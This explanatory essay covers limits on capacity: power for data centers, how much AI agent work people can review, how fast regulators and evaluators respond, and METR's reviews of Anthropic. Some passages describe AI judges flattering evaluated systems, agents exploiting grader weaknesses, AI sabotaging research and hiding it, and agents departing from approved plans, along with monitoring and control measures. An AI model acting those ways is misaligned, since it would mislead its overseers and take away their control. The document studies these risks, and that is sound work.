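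On-site power is a limited shortcut because the plants still need turbines, and turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025. An isolated site also needs more turbines to meet the same demand, because it has to keep its own spares instead of relying on other plants on the grid. The IEA calculates that on-site gas plants need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center's demand, so a 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW. If turbine supply is the limit, installing turbines on-site would therefore meet less total demand than adding them to the grid.

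### Who pays

New customers can raise or lower the average cost of electricity, depending on how much it costs to serve them. Suppose a grid's plants and lines cost $10 billion a year and it sells 100 terawatt-hours, so the average cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centers add 20 terawatt-hours and the grid has room for them, the same costs are spread over 120 terawatt-hours and the average falls to 8.3 cents. If serving them adds $3 billion a year, the average rises to 10.8 cents. It stays at 10 cents if the added cost is $2 billion a year.

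Kauf compares American states and several countries between 2019 and 2024 and concludes that growth in demand doesn't necessarily raise prices. Most of that period came before the AI boom, when many grids had more spare capacity. A grid that already has little spare capacity is closer to the case with $3 billion of new spending.

*Large-load tariffs*, special rates for very big customers, are designed to keep other customers from paying the extra cost. They typically require a data center to pay for most of the capacity it reserves, even if it doesn't use it. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on lines and plants for one site, which then uses half of what it reserved. If the site pays only for what it uses, other customers cover $50 million. With a minimum charge of 80 percent, they cover $20 million. A minimum charge also discourages data centers from requesting more capacity than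 they need, which makes the utility's forecast more reliable.

Tariffs also have limits. If the developer goes bankrupt, a minimum charge is worth only as much as the deposit or guarantee behind it. Where power plants sell into a shared market, as in much of PJM's area, a shortage raises the price for every buyer, including those whose own utility has no data centers. Only more supply or lower peak demand prevents that, so tariffs alone may protect households from the cost of a substation but leave them paying more for power.

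### Data centers that help the grid

The batteries and generators that caused the trouble in Virginia could also relieve a power shortage. In July, data centers drawing almost 4 GW left the grid within two minutes, and their computers kept running. On a hot evening when power is short, the same response would help the grid about as much as four large power plants. Savalia argues that ride-through and flexibility rely on the same equipment and settings, and that the industry can't credibly sell flexibility until it has demonstrated ride-through. Savalia has an interest in the industry's success, but is also making a demand of it.

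FERC has directed six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers, including the options for customers willing to curtail their power use. As a result, developers may soon be able to connect earlier if they agree to curtail. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, about a fifth of their average power use, though batteries run down. Diesel generators can run longer, but air-quality rules often restrict their use outside emergencies.

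For this to work, a grid operator has to control when the sites leave the grid and return. If several gigawatts of demand come back at once, plants that have just reduced their output have to raise it again immediately. In its Level 3 alert, NERC already asks planners to find out how fast each site's demand can rise and fall, and PJM says it will develop limits on that speed after its ride-through rules.

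## How much AI work people can supervise

When the people who check AI's work fall far behind, the overload can go unnoticed because approvals still go out on time. Power grid operators, by contrast, notice an overload within seconds.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the load on reviewers with two numbers. V is the number of items that need review in a given period, and L is the time a reviewer needs to examine one of them properly. If reviewers have C hours available in that period, they can do the job only as long as

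V × L ≤ C

The ratio V × L / C is the reviewers' utilization. When it exceeds 100 percent, reviewers can avoid a queue by spending less time on each item. Rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act require people to oversee high-risk systems but do not specify how reviewing capacity should keep up with the volume.

Naito divides L into three kinds of work. Reviewers first identify what sort of statement each passage is, such as a reported fact, an inference or a calculation, because each needs a different check. They then judge the passage, and finally respond to it, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection or writing a patch. More accurate AI mainly shortens the judging, partly because reviewers check less carefully. Responding can take more time in total because a better model produces more items worth acting on, as curl's maintainers found.

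Naito calls the constraint "an uncalibrated hypothesis". The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but nobody has measured L and C for a typical court or journal, and C shrinks when reviewers are tired. There is better evidence about the effects of spending less time on each item. In one study Naito cites, patent examiners got fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

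### One reviewer and a growing number of agents

Suppose a reviewer has 30 hours a week to check AI agents' work. Each agent finishes 20 items a week and each item takes 15 minutes to check, so the reviewer can properly supervise six agents. One item in twenty contains a serious error. A reviewer who spends the full 15 minutes on each item catches 80 percent of these errors, and spending less time lowers the catch rate proportionally.

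| Agents | Items a week | Minutes per item | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 6 | 120 | 15 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4% |
| 12 | 240 | 7.5 | 12 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 2% |
| 24 | 480 | 3.75 | 24 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 1% |

Beyond six agents, the reviewer catches the same number of errors every week and misses all the additional ones. Going from six to 24 agents quadruples output but increases missed errors 16-fold, and these don't appear in the records until they cause damage somewhere else. Until then, a manager who looks only at the records sees higher output, no queue, and a drop in the share of rejected items from 4 to 1 percent, as there would be if the agents had become more reliable.

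More errors can get through even when the model improves. If the agents' error rate halves while the team grows from six agents to 24, the agents make 12 errors a week and the reviewer catches 2.4 of them. The other 9.6 get through, eight times as many as before.

The proportional catch rate is a crude assumption. Reviewers find obvious mistakes in the first minute, so a hurried reviewer may catch more errors than the table shows. But three minutes may be no help with an error that the reviewer can find only by reconstructing how the agent reached its answer.

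### How much time extra reviewers buy

Reviewers' spare capacity runs out in the same way as a surplus of chips. If the load grows by a fraction g each year, a team of fixed size that starts with s times the capacity it needs can keep up for

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years. The reviewer in the example has three times the necessary capacity when supervising two agents. If the number of agents doubles every six months (g = 3), the reviewer reaches the limit in 0.79 years, or about nine and a half months. A second reviewer postpones that by six months, and so does a tool that halves the time per item. At a growth rate of 30 percent a year, Naito calculates, doubling capacity buys 2.6 years, and a permanent 95 percent cut in the load buys 11.4. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

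Hiring a fixed number of people every year doesn't change this conclusion, because a load that compounds eventually outgrows a staff that grows linearly. The load may not compound forever, but the number of agents each person can run has no obvious ceiling.

Naito's simulation compares three policies for an institution that reviews outside submissions, such as a patent office. The first only adds reviewers, by 10 to 20 percent of the original capacity each year. The second also limits submissions per verified person, so the total can at most double. The third adds a penalty for unusually long or complicated submissions. Across 100,000 runs, the institution starts at 10 to 50 percent of its review capacity, submissions grow 10 to 27 percent a year, and the time needed to review each one grows 10 to 40 percent a year. In the median run, overload arrives in year five with hiring alone and in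 year eight with all three measures.

The three extra years depend heavily on the assumed ranges. Naito has no direct evidence that the time per item is growing. In the runs where that time stays constant, the limit on submissions keeps the load within capacity for the full 30 years and the penalty adds nothing. If submitters learn to get around the penalty within about six years, the full package outlasts plain hiring in fewer than half of the runs. Even when the package works as intended, half of the demand exceeds capacity by year ten in the median run, so the institution still has to turn people away or make them wait.

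Some real surges have been much faster than the simulation's main case. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and trade publications linked the jump to AI drafting. In Naito's simulation, hiring alone fails within two years in the median run when volume grows 50 to 100 percent a year.

### What happens to a reviewer's attention

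*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, uses the term *oversight saturation* for the condition in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. The activity compounds with the number of agents, and saturation can set in long before any particular failure gets through. The framework lists four ways in which scrutiny weakens: automation bias, decision fatigue, disengagement and loss of skill. Most measurements of these effects come from medicine, aviation and education, so they indicate the direction of each effect better than its size among people who supervise AI agents.

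*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated suggestion over one's own judgment. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 45 percent. Overload probably doesn't explain these errors, since there were only 50 images to read. Keeping V × L below C is necessary for good review, but it doesn't guarantee it.

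The best-known evidence for decision fatigue is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Judges ruled in prisoners' favor about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session and almost never just before a break. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in each session, which may account for much of the pattern. A 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, which is closer to the work of approving AI output, examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders. Each additional reminder during a visit made clinicians 30 percent less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders were especially harmful to acceptance, while overall workload had no measurable effect. If this carries over to AI, reducing the number of requests may help more than giving reviewers more time.

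*Disengagement* sets in when a machine nearly always works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with volunteers who did several simulated flying tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. When the system's reliability alternated between high and low, the volunteers noticed 82 percent of its failures. When it stayed constant, they noticed about a third. The difference vanished when monitoring the engines was their only job, which suggests that people shift their attention from a steady machine to other work. Rare errors are also harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for an object missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. As AI agents improve, their reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining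 errors.

*Loss of skill* reduces how much AI work people can supervise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers before and after the centers introduced an AI system that points out suspicious growths. When doctors worked without the AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The comparison was not randomized, so other changes at the centers may have contributed. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students who practiced alone, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so the effect on skill depends a great deal on how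 people use the tool.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for these problems when AI is used to develop better AI, which may be where they matter most. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity, which here includes expertise and tools as well as hours, limits how much people can provide. *Achieved oversight* is how much takes place, and the *oversight gap* is demand minus achieved oversight. In the example, 24 agents need 120 hours of oversight a week, and the reviewer has a capacity of 30. If other deadlines leave only 20 hours for reviewing, the gap is 100 hours. A second reviewer with the same deadlines would reduce it only to 80.

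Automating research could narrow or widen the gap between how much work AI does and how much people can supervise. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, and AI agents leave much fuller logs than human colleagues do. But a company can use the saved time to make faster progress instead. It may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to spot errors. If progress speeds up, each decision about a new model also has higher stakes.

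Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for following these changes. Six of them bear most directly on oversight:

| Metric | What it would show | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which an AI has orders to sabotage research | Share of attempts that the company's checks catch | An AI under orders may act differently from one in normal use |
| Survey of AI's part in major decisions | Demand for oversight, and how much took place | Staff may understate AI's role |
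| Software that tracks researchers' time | Hours spent checking AI output | Hours do not show how closely people read |
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | The gap itself, most directly | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| Incidents in which an AI subverted real work | Growth in demand | An AI may hide its attempts |
| List of actions an AI may take without approval | Demand for oversight | Rules can differ from practice |

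Counting defects would reveal the most, but Chan and colleagues think it would also take the most effort, because companies would have to tag AI-made work and follow it for months. They suggest starting with the time tracking, the survey of decisions and the permission lists. Several of these figures are commercially sensitive, so the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting for some of them.

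### AI as the reviewer

One proposal is to have AI review the work of AI agents, at whatever volume they produce it. Researchers call the underlying problem *scalable oversight*. The British government's AI Security Institute defines it as correctly rewarding the behavior people intend, even where they can't judge it efficiently. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes a case that may not be far off, in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

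An AI reviewer that makes errors can still save a great deal of work. Naito objects that an accountable person would have to check the reviewer's judgments too, but that sets the bar too high. Suppose an AI reviewer first reads the 480 weekly items from the 24 agents. It flags three quarters of the bad items and mistakenly flags a tenth of the good ones. The human needs 16 hours to examine the 64 flagged items properly and spends the other 14 hours on a random sample of the rest. About nine errors a week now get through instead of 19.

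The benefit shrinks if the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agents. If it flags only a quarter of the bad items, about 17 errors get through. If the human also trusts the filter and stops sampling unflagged items, the number returns to 19. Reid and colleagues warn that language models acting as judges can share errors with the systems they evaluate, or flatter them, and that an agent whose training rewards good grades may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

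*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published in August, is a benchmark of how well models judge difficult work. Claude wrote AI safety research proposals for it, and experienced researchers scored them. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 percent of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments they held strongly after discussing them in pairs. Keeping only the pairs of proposals with clearly different scores left 92 comparisons, on which estimated agreement was 77 percent.

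The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs of proposals, which is barely distinguishable from guessing because the margin of error is about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance, so general progress in AI has evidently not carried over to this test. But the test measures agreement with experts, not which proposals would have led to better research. A model loses points whenever it disagrees with the experts, even though it may be right on some pairs.

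An AI reviewer's instructions also make a large difference. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests AI judgment of research proposals, the open model Llama 3.3 caught 5.4 percent of the proposals that experts considered weak. A harsher prompt raised this to 55.6 percent, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the strong proposals, none of which it had rejected before. Llama 3.3 is an old model, and newer ones may be better judges. Still, an organization that uses an AI reviewer has to choose how strict to make it, and it needs some cases with known answers to choose sensibly.

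Models do much better on problems where a result can show whether they succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten failures of AI behavior, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks can measure. The agents proposed training methods that significantly reduced all ten.

### Work that is cheap to check

Work is easy to verify when checking it takes far less effort than doing it and gives a dependable answer. The clearest case is a mathematical proof in a language such as Lean, where a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People have to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, to make sure it means what they intended, so their review takes no longer for a proof of a million lines than for one of a hundred. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra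 and Sol*, mentions a newly announced Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

Most work falls short of this standard, though some of it comes close:

| Work | How to check it | What people still have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | A program checks every step | Whether the formal statement is the right one |
| Software flaw reported with a working attack | Run the attack | How serious the flaw is and how to fix it |
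| Code with thorough tests | Run the tests | Whatever the tests leave out |
| Legal advice | A qualified lawyer reads it | Nearly everything |
| Long-term plan or research proposal | Ask experts, or wait for the outcome | Nearly everything |

Reid and colleagues call software engineering the exception among the jobs that agents do, because programs can test the output and errors surface quickly. Tests are still only a partial check, since some of the AI-written security fixes studied by Mierczuk and colleagues passed their tests without removing the flaw. Ordinary office work is even harder to check. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, so somebody still has to check the results.

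Organizations can move some work up the table by asking for it in a form easier to check. A maintainer might accept only flaw reports that include a working attack, and a manager might require every figure in an agent's summary to link to its source record. Both rules lower L by moving effort from the reviewer to the agent, whose time is cheaper. Neither helps much with questions of judgment, such as whether a project is worth doing.

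### Making limited attention go further

Reviewers can measure the quality of agents' work with little effort by checking a random sample. If a reviewer carefully examines 300 random items and finds no errors, the error rate is very likely below 1 percent. This takes 75 hours at 15 minutes an item, and the same sample size is enough whether the agents produced 3,000 items or three million. But sampling finds only a few of the individual errors, and it is impractical for very rare ones, since ruling out an error rate of one in a million would take about three million checks.

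Reviewers therefore have to sort work by how much harm an error could do. Reid and colleagues recommend that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and that people review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. Suppose 40 of the 480 weekly items need human review, such as payments or deletions. The reviewer can spend half an hour on each, which takes 20 hours, and use the other ten hours to check a random 40 of the remaining 440. This method depends on accurate sorting, because a dangerous item placed in the low-risk group has only a one in eleven chance of being reviewed.

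Reviewers can also make better decisions when they have fewer to make. If an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and the reviewer spends ten seconds on each request, the reviews take about eight minutes. In that time, the reviewer could instead read one plan that explains the goal, the evidence, the main risks and how to undo each step. Reid and colleagues suggest approving agents' plans as one possible way to govern general-purpose agents. Because an agent might depart from its approved plan, software has to block actions outside it. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or reverse what it has done.

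An organization can test whether reviewers are saturated by slipping known errors into the work they review and counting how many they catch. In the example, a reviewer with six agents would catch 16 of 20 planted errors, and a reviewer with 24 agents would catch four. This test can show whether the rejection rate fell because the agents improved or because the reviewer was tired, which the rate alone could not. Reid and colleagues also advise setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the agents' work exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. They also recommend leaving some decisions for people to make unaided, so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills.

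In the example, enforcing the load limit means pausing 18 of the 24 agents and giving up three quarters of the output. A manager can see that loss immediately, but not the reduction in errors, because nobody has counted them. Companies are therefore unlikely to set such limits, or keep to them, without something like the planted errors to show the benefit.

When outsiders submit the work, the reviewing organization can't pause their agents, but it can limit how much each person submits. The preprint server arXiv set a limit of two submissions a month in 2026. However, limits and fees tend to shift the burden. Naito reports that after the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Applications whose length costs almost nothing have been getting longer for two decades. AI makes it easy to rewrite applications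 in these ways.

Naito's proposed penalty therefore combines several counts, such as pages, claims and references, and takes a person's time instead of money. Someone whose submission scored eight times the threshold might have to wait 16 hours at an office that verifies their identity. Naito uses this only to prove that such a system is possible and doesn't recommend it, because it would fall hardest on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office.

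Limits also keep out good work. A cap on reports to curl would have reduced the number its maintainers had to handle in 2026, but most of those reports described real problems, and the flaws described in the excluded ones would have stayed in the software. Courts have even less room to refuse work, since access to them is a right. They already cap the length of some briefs, and some require people with a history of abusive lawsuits to get a judge's permission before filing another without a lawyer. The judge has to consider the merits of the case before deciding, which takes some of the time the rule is meant to save.

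## How quickly regulators, courts and outside evaluators can respond

A court that can't refuse cases has to wait for legislators to give it more judges or simpler procedures. The capacity of regulators and the outside organizations that test AI models also grows through decisions that take months or years, while AI companies release new systems every few months.

### Adding up the delay

A regulator facing a new danger usually has to notice the harm, find its cause, write a rule, hire people who can apply it, and get companies to comply. Writing the rule tends to take longest. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average to finish, with a range of one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average.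 Hiring a federal employee takes about 100 days, not counting training.

The rule-writing figures below follow the 2009 audit. The others are rough assumptions for illustration.

| Step | Fast response (months) | Ordinary response (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | 1 | 6 |
| Gathering evidence | 6 | 12 |
| Writing the rule | 12 | 48 |
| Hiring and training | 6 | 9 |
| Getting companies to comply | 6 | 12 |
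| Total | 31 | 87 |

An authority can save some months by hiring staff while it writes the rule. Grid regulators may have a binding ride-through rule for new data centers 30 months after the first large disconnection, which is close to the total for a fast response.

Anthropic alone released at least four major models between February and November 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. At a rate of one every three months, about ten models would come out during a fast institutional response.

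Some rules, such as a ban on selling forged medical records, don't need rewriting for each new model. Slow responses do more damage when the hazard changes or when officials work from old measurements. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, published in May 2026, policy researchers Nagar and Eaves warn that governments' technical information may be months or even years out of date. Their article says the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. By November, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

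### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton began the first commercially successful steamboat service in 1807, on the Hudson River. Steamboats made upstream travel practical, and their number on the Mississippi and its tributaries grew from about 70 in 1820 to more than 500 in 1840. The US Patent Office later counted 233 boiler explosions between 1816 and 1848, which killed more than 2,500 people.

Congress first took up steamboat boiler explosions in 1824, after one in New York harbor, but passed nothing. Many members doubted that the federal government should regulate private boats, and people disagreed about why boilers burst. One popular theory was that red-hot iron released hydrogen from water, and the hydrogen then exploded. In 1830 the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers built a small boiler with glass windows so they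 could watch what happened inside. They ruled out the hydrogen theory and traced explosions to ordinary causes such as excessive pressure, low water and bad iron. Their 1836 report came with a draft law.

Congress passed a steamboat safety law in July 1838, three months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law required an inspection of every boiler twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should test or know. Boat owners paid inspectors a fee for each inspection, so an inspector who failed many boats had little to gain. Engineers needed no license. Explosions continued, and deaths were especially high around 1850.

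The law of 1852 was much more specific. It capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test boilers every year with water at higher pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke their licenses. The government paid the inspectors salaries. Nine supervising inspectors met every year to revise the detailed rules, so Congress didn't have to pass a new law for each change.

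By the usual count, about 50 explosions killed some 1,150 people from 1848 to 1852, and about 20 killed some 220 from 1854 to 1858. A few disasters account for many of the deaths in any five-year period, so the exact size of the drop means little. But the number of explosions fell too, and the western fleet didn't shrink in the 1850s. The law exempted freight boats, ferries and tugs, and it depended on people following it. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and running on a hastily patched boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed more than 1,100 people.

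The independent, salaried inspectors probably mattered as much as the technical standards, because the 1838 law had also required inspections. Congress also benefited from evidence that was still valid 16 years after the report, since boilers in 1852 worked on the same principles as the one studied in Philadelphia. If an authority took 16 years to act on a 2026 study of AI models, the study would no longer describe the models in use.

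### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law so far, has taken years even though lawmakers started work on it before most people had used a chatbot.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Lawmakers agree on the text | 32 |
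| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses begin | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin | 63 |
| December 2027 | Start the Commission later proposed for many high-risk uses | 79 |
| August 2028 | Start the Commission later proposed for AI inside regulated products | 87 |

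Many of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or helping decide who gets a loan, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

### How many people the authorities have

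The European Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up its AI Office in 2024. Britain gave its AI institute an initial £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute's first year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by comparison, has nearly 3,000 employees and oversees about 94 commercial reactors. The comparison is loose because the British and American institutes mainly test models and advise, while the nuclear agency licenses and inspects.

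European and British staff numbers are less inadequate than they look if the job is only to follow the leading developers. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. A permanent team of six at each of ten developers would take 60 people. Supervising the thousands of firms that build products on those models would take far more, and much of that work falls to national authorities, which also have other duties. Public agencies must also compete for specialists with AI companies, which pay much more.

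### More filings, applications and comments

People are using AI to send authorities more work while those authorities are still preparing rules for it. The French legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, such as citations to cases that never existed. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. A chatbot produces a false citation in seconds, but an opposing lawyer or a clerk may need 15 minutes to confirm that the case doesn't exist. The database is a poor measure of total workload because it records only bad AI output. It leaves out well-drafted complaints that AI helps people write who could never have afforded a lawyer, and these also take judges' time.

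In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, said that AI tools had enabled applicants to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. It limited each researcher to six applications a year. NIH also said that few researchers had ever exceeded six, so the limit protects reviewers from a small group of frequent applicants without affecting most others.

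Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, grew from about 9,500 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Much of that growth reflects more people and money in the field, and nobody knows how much reflects faster writing with AI. Reviewers have started to use AI too. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined about 75,800 reviews written for the 2026 ICLR conference and classed 21 percent as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but a figure that high suggests that conferences have less human review capacity than the number of reviews implies.

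Public consultations were vulnerable to fake comments before modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A 19-year-old student had sent more than seven million of them with simple software. An agency could detect many of these fakes by looking for repeated text and invented names. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal in Idaho, more than half of all those received, and then withdrew them. People who tried to tell them from real comments did no better than chance. In 2025, opponents of a plan to phase out gas appliances in Southern California used an AI-assisted service to send the regional air regulator more than 20,000 comments. Staff can't discard all such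 comments, because some come from real people who agree with what they say.

### A model of an overwhelmed funding agency

In *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, Ray (2026) models what happens if a funding agency uses AI to clear its backlog. In the model, scientists who think politics is driving funding decisions may refuse to review, flood the agency with extra proposals, or both. Members of the public accept AI review, reject it or sue. The agency decides how much AI to use and how much to pay human reviewers.

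Take the normal workload, and the reviewing capacity that matches it, as 1. If a share r of scientists refuse to review and a share p flood the agency, the shortfall is r + χp, where χ is the extra load from each flooder, set at 1.5. The share of its possible AI reviewing that the agency must switch on is

φ = (r + χp) / β

where β is the capacity that full use of AI would add. Suppose β is 0.8. If 10 percent refuse and 20 percent flood, the shortfall is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the agency closes it by using half of its AI capacity. If 60 percent flood, the shortfall is 1.0, and even full use of AI leaves a fifth of a normal workload undone.

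Scientists and the public tend to copy whatever seems to be working for others. Refusing to review becomes more attractive once enough colleagues do it, so a small protest can spread quickly. Raising reviewers' pay can keep participation steady within a budget, but in a politicized crisis the public may see emergency pay as a bribe.

The equation for φ doesn't include public trust, so an agency can process every application and still lose its authority, or regain trust while its backlog persists. Under the model's standard assumption about how chance affects individual behavior, every simulated agency ended up with an unmanageable backlog, and chance affected only whether trust recovered. Under a coarser assumption about chance, roughly half of the agencies recovered fully, and about one in six kept processing grants after trust had collapsed.

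Ray hasn't fitted the model to any real agency. In the model, scientists flood the agency with applications as a protest, whereas NIH's flood came from applicants who wanted money. NIH and the National Science Foundation also currently prohibit AI in peer review. The size of the shortfall doesn't depend on the motive, though. If nobody refuses to review and 40 percent of scientists use AI to write 1.5 extra applications' worth of work each, the shortfall is 0.6. A cap on applications lowers χ directly, without the risk to trust that AI reviewers bring.

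### Tests that models outgrow

Outside evaluators are supposed to give governments early warning. One of them, METR, is best known for measuring a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

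METR measures how hard a task is by timing people who do it, which takes more labor as models improve and the tasks get longer. If three people each tried 50 tasks that take 27 hours, the testing would require 4,050 hours, or about two working years. If building the tests takes 12 months and the length of the tasks models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that length will have grown tenfold by the time the tests are ready. Testing 270-hour tasks the same way would take about 20 working years.

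Evaluators are running out of tasks hard enough to measure the most capable AI models. Most tasks behind METR's original time-horizon measure took people eight hours or less, and even the newly expanded set was nearly exhausted by February, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgment partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may force it to publish measurements late or skip some models.

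Much important work also has no answer key, a problem that longer tests would not solve. The November update included tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scores on these tasks are rising too. METR rates models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But each score takes an expert's time, and experts can disagree.

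AI models complete shorter tasks in real work than tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's measure of task length with data that OpenAI and Google published about use by their own staff. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Because the comparison is between extrapolations and messy office work, neither kind of figure is simply the right one. A regulator who wanted a legal threshold based on task length would have to choose between them, and the choice could decide whether the rule covered a model.

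### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) assessing the models it had on July 15. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

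A safety case that rests on a model's limited capabilities goes out of date quickly, because it holds only until a more capable model arrives. The review came out on October 20, 97 days after the date the report covers. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the length of tasks models can complete grew by about 85 percent in between. Strong safeguards might still have worked on a more capable model.

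The review was also small. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR has since gained much better access, but it can't always share what it learns. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. ABC News reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the study's main finding was that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and outsiders have to take much of the basis for that on trust.

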